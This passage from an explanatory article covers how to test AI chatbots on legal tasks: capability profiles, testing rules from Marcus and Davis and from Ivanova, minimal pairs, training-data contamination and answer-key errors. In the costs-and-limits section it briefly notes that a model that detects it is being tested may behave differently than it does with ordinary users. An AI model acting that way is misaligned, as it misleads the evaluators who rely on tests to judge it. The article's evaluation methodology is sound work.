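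Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. They compare an ability to a high jumper's best height. A coach who knows that an athlete's best is two metres can predict that she will fail at three, but can't predict this from her 85% success rate without also knowing how high the bars were.

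Their method falls short of this comparison because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task required. The result therefore can't show whether a system has enough of each ability to do the task. Prunty and colleagues recommend using it to choose which tasks to try a system on, then running a pilot, much as an employer might follow an aptitude test with a probationary period. The contract test could be part of such a pilot.

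### Rules from other testers

In Communications of the ACM in 2023, Marcus and Davis published a list of rules for testing chatbots. Several match the steps above, namely the rules against using famous puzzles, assuming that a system that answers a hard question can answer an easy one, and asking trick questions that would fool a ten-year-old.

Some of the reasons Marcus and Davis gave for their advice hold up less well today. To illustrate their rule about hard and easy questions, they claimed that AI systems could not count reliably. Current systems can write a short program to count the words in a document, although some still fail to count loops in a picture. The rule is sound, but it needs new examples. Marcus and Davis also advised against asking for facts that are in Wikipedia, because they would be in the system's training data. Many chatbots now search the web, so such a question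 may fairly test whether a system can find and report a fact, but it is still a poor test of reasoning.

Marcus and Davis suggested testing a system in several languages, and doubted that a system understands a problem it can solve only in English. Testing in other languages is a good idea, especially for a service whose users speak them. But a system that fails in another language may still understand the problem, just as a lawyer who misreads a lease in her second language may understand leases well. Marcus and Davis also invited readers to send interesting failures to an online collection, which is a good source of ideas for test items but can't show how often systems fail.

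Ivanova's list of 14 recommendations focuses more on fairness. For example, if people get instructions before a test, the model should get them too. She also argues that success on 20 varied tests of logical reasoning is much better evidence than success on one, because the same shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them. Bean and colleagues make many similar recommendations to benchmark developers.

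The right way to prompt a chatbot in a test depends on the claim being tested. To compare the chatbot with a trainee lawyer, the office should give both the same instructions, following Ivanova's advice to test people and models under similar conditions. To find out what the chatbot can do at its best, the office should use the best prompt it can find. To predict how well tenants will do with it, the office should use questions written by tenants, including leading ones.

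### Costs and limits

Writing good items takes time. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to write each pair and two others each need 5 minutes per question, 50 pairs take about 33 hours of legal work. Generating thousands of items is cheaper, but the quality suffers. Ivanova describes a larger successor to the Winograd test, written by online workers, that contained typos, bad grammar and the assumption that someone good at maths is probably a professor.

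In half an hour, a single user can write a useful test of five minimal pairs about their own work. A system that guesses would get all five pairs right only about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 32 for five separate yes-or-no questions.

Once the office publishes its 50 pairs, they may end up in the next model's training data, which would make them less useful as a test. Marcus and Davis asked companies to let testers mark items as off limits for training. Without that guarantee, the office could publish half the pairs and show the rest only to people who want to check its work, though this would make the test less open. Even unpublished pairs pass through the company's computers when the office runs the test. Companies also update their models, so the report should give the date and version, and a later test should use new pairs. A model that detects a test may also behave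 differently than it does with ordinary users.

The hardest problem is marking a system that is more accurate than the tester. A lawyer's answer key for questions about a lease may be wrong where the chatbot is right. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the chatbot's score but never lower it, because nobody will find the questions where the chatbot and the key made the same mistake. A fairer method is to have a second lawyer recheck those answers along with an equal number marked right, without telling her which are which.

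Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by starting with a known answer. Hiding a contradiction in a 200-page contract is much easier than finding one. A tester who changes one date in a consistent contract knows where the error is, and can ask a system to check both the original and the altered version for contradictions. This works only for the kinds of error a tester can think of planting. If the system also reports a contradiction in the original, someone has to read the clauses it names before marking the report as a false alarm.
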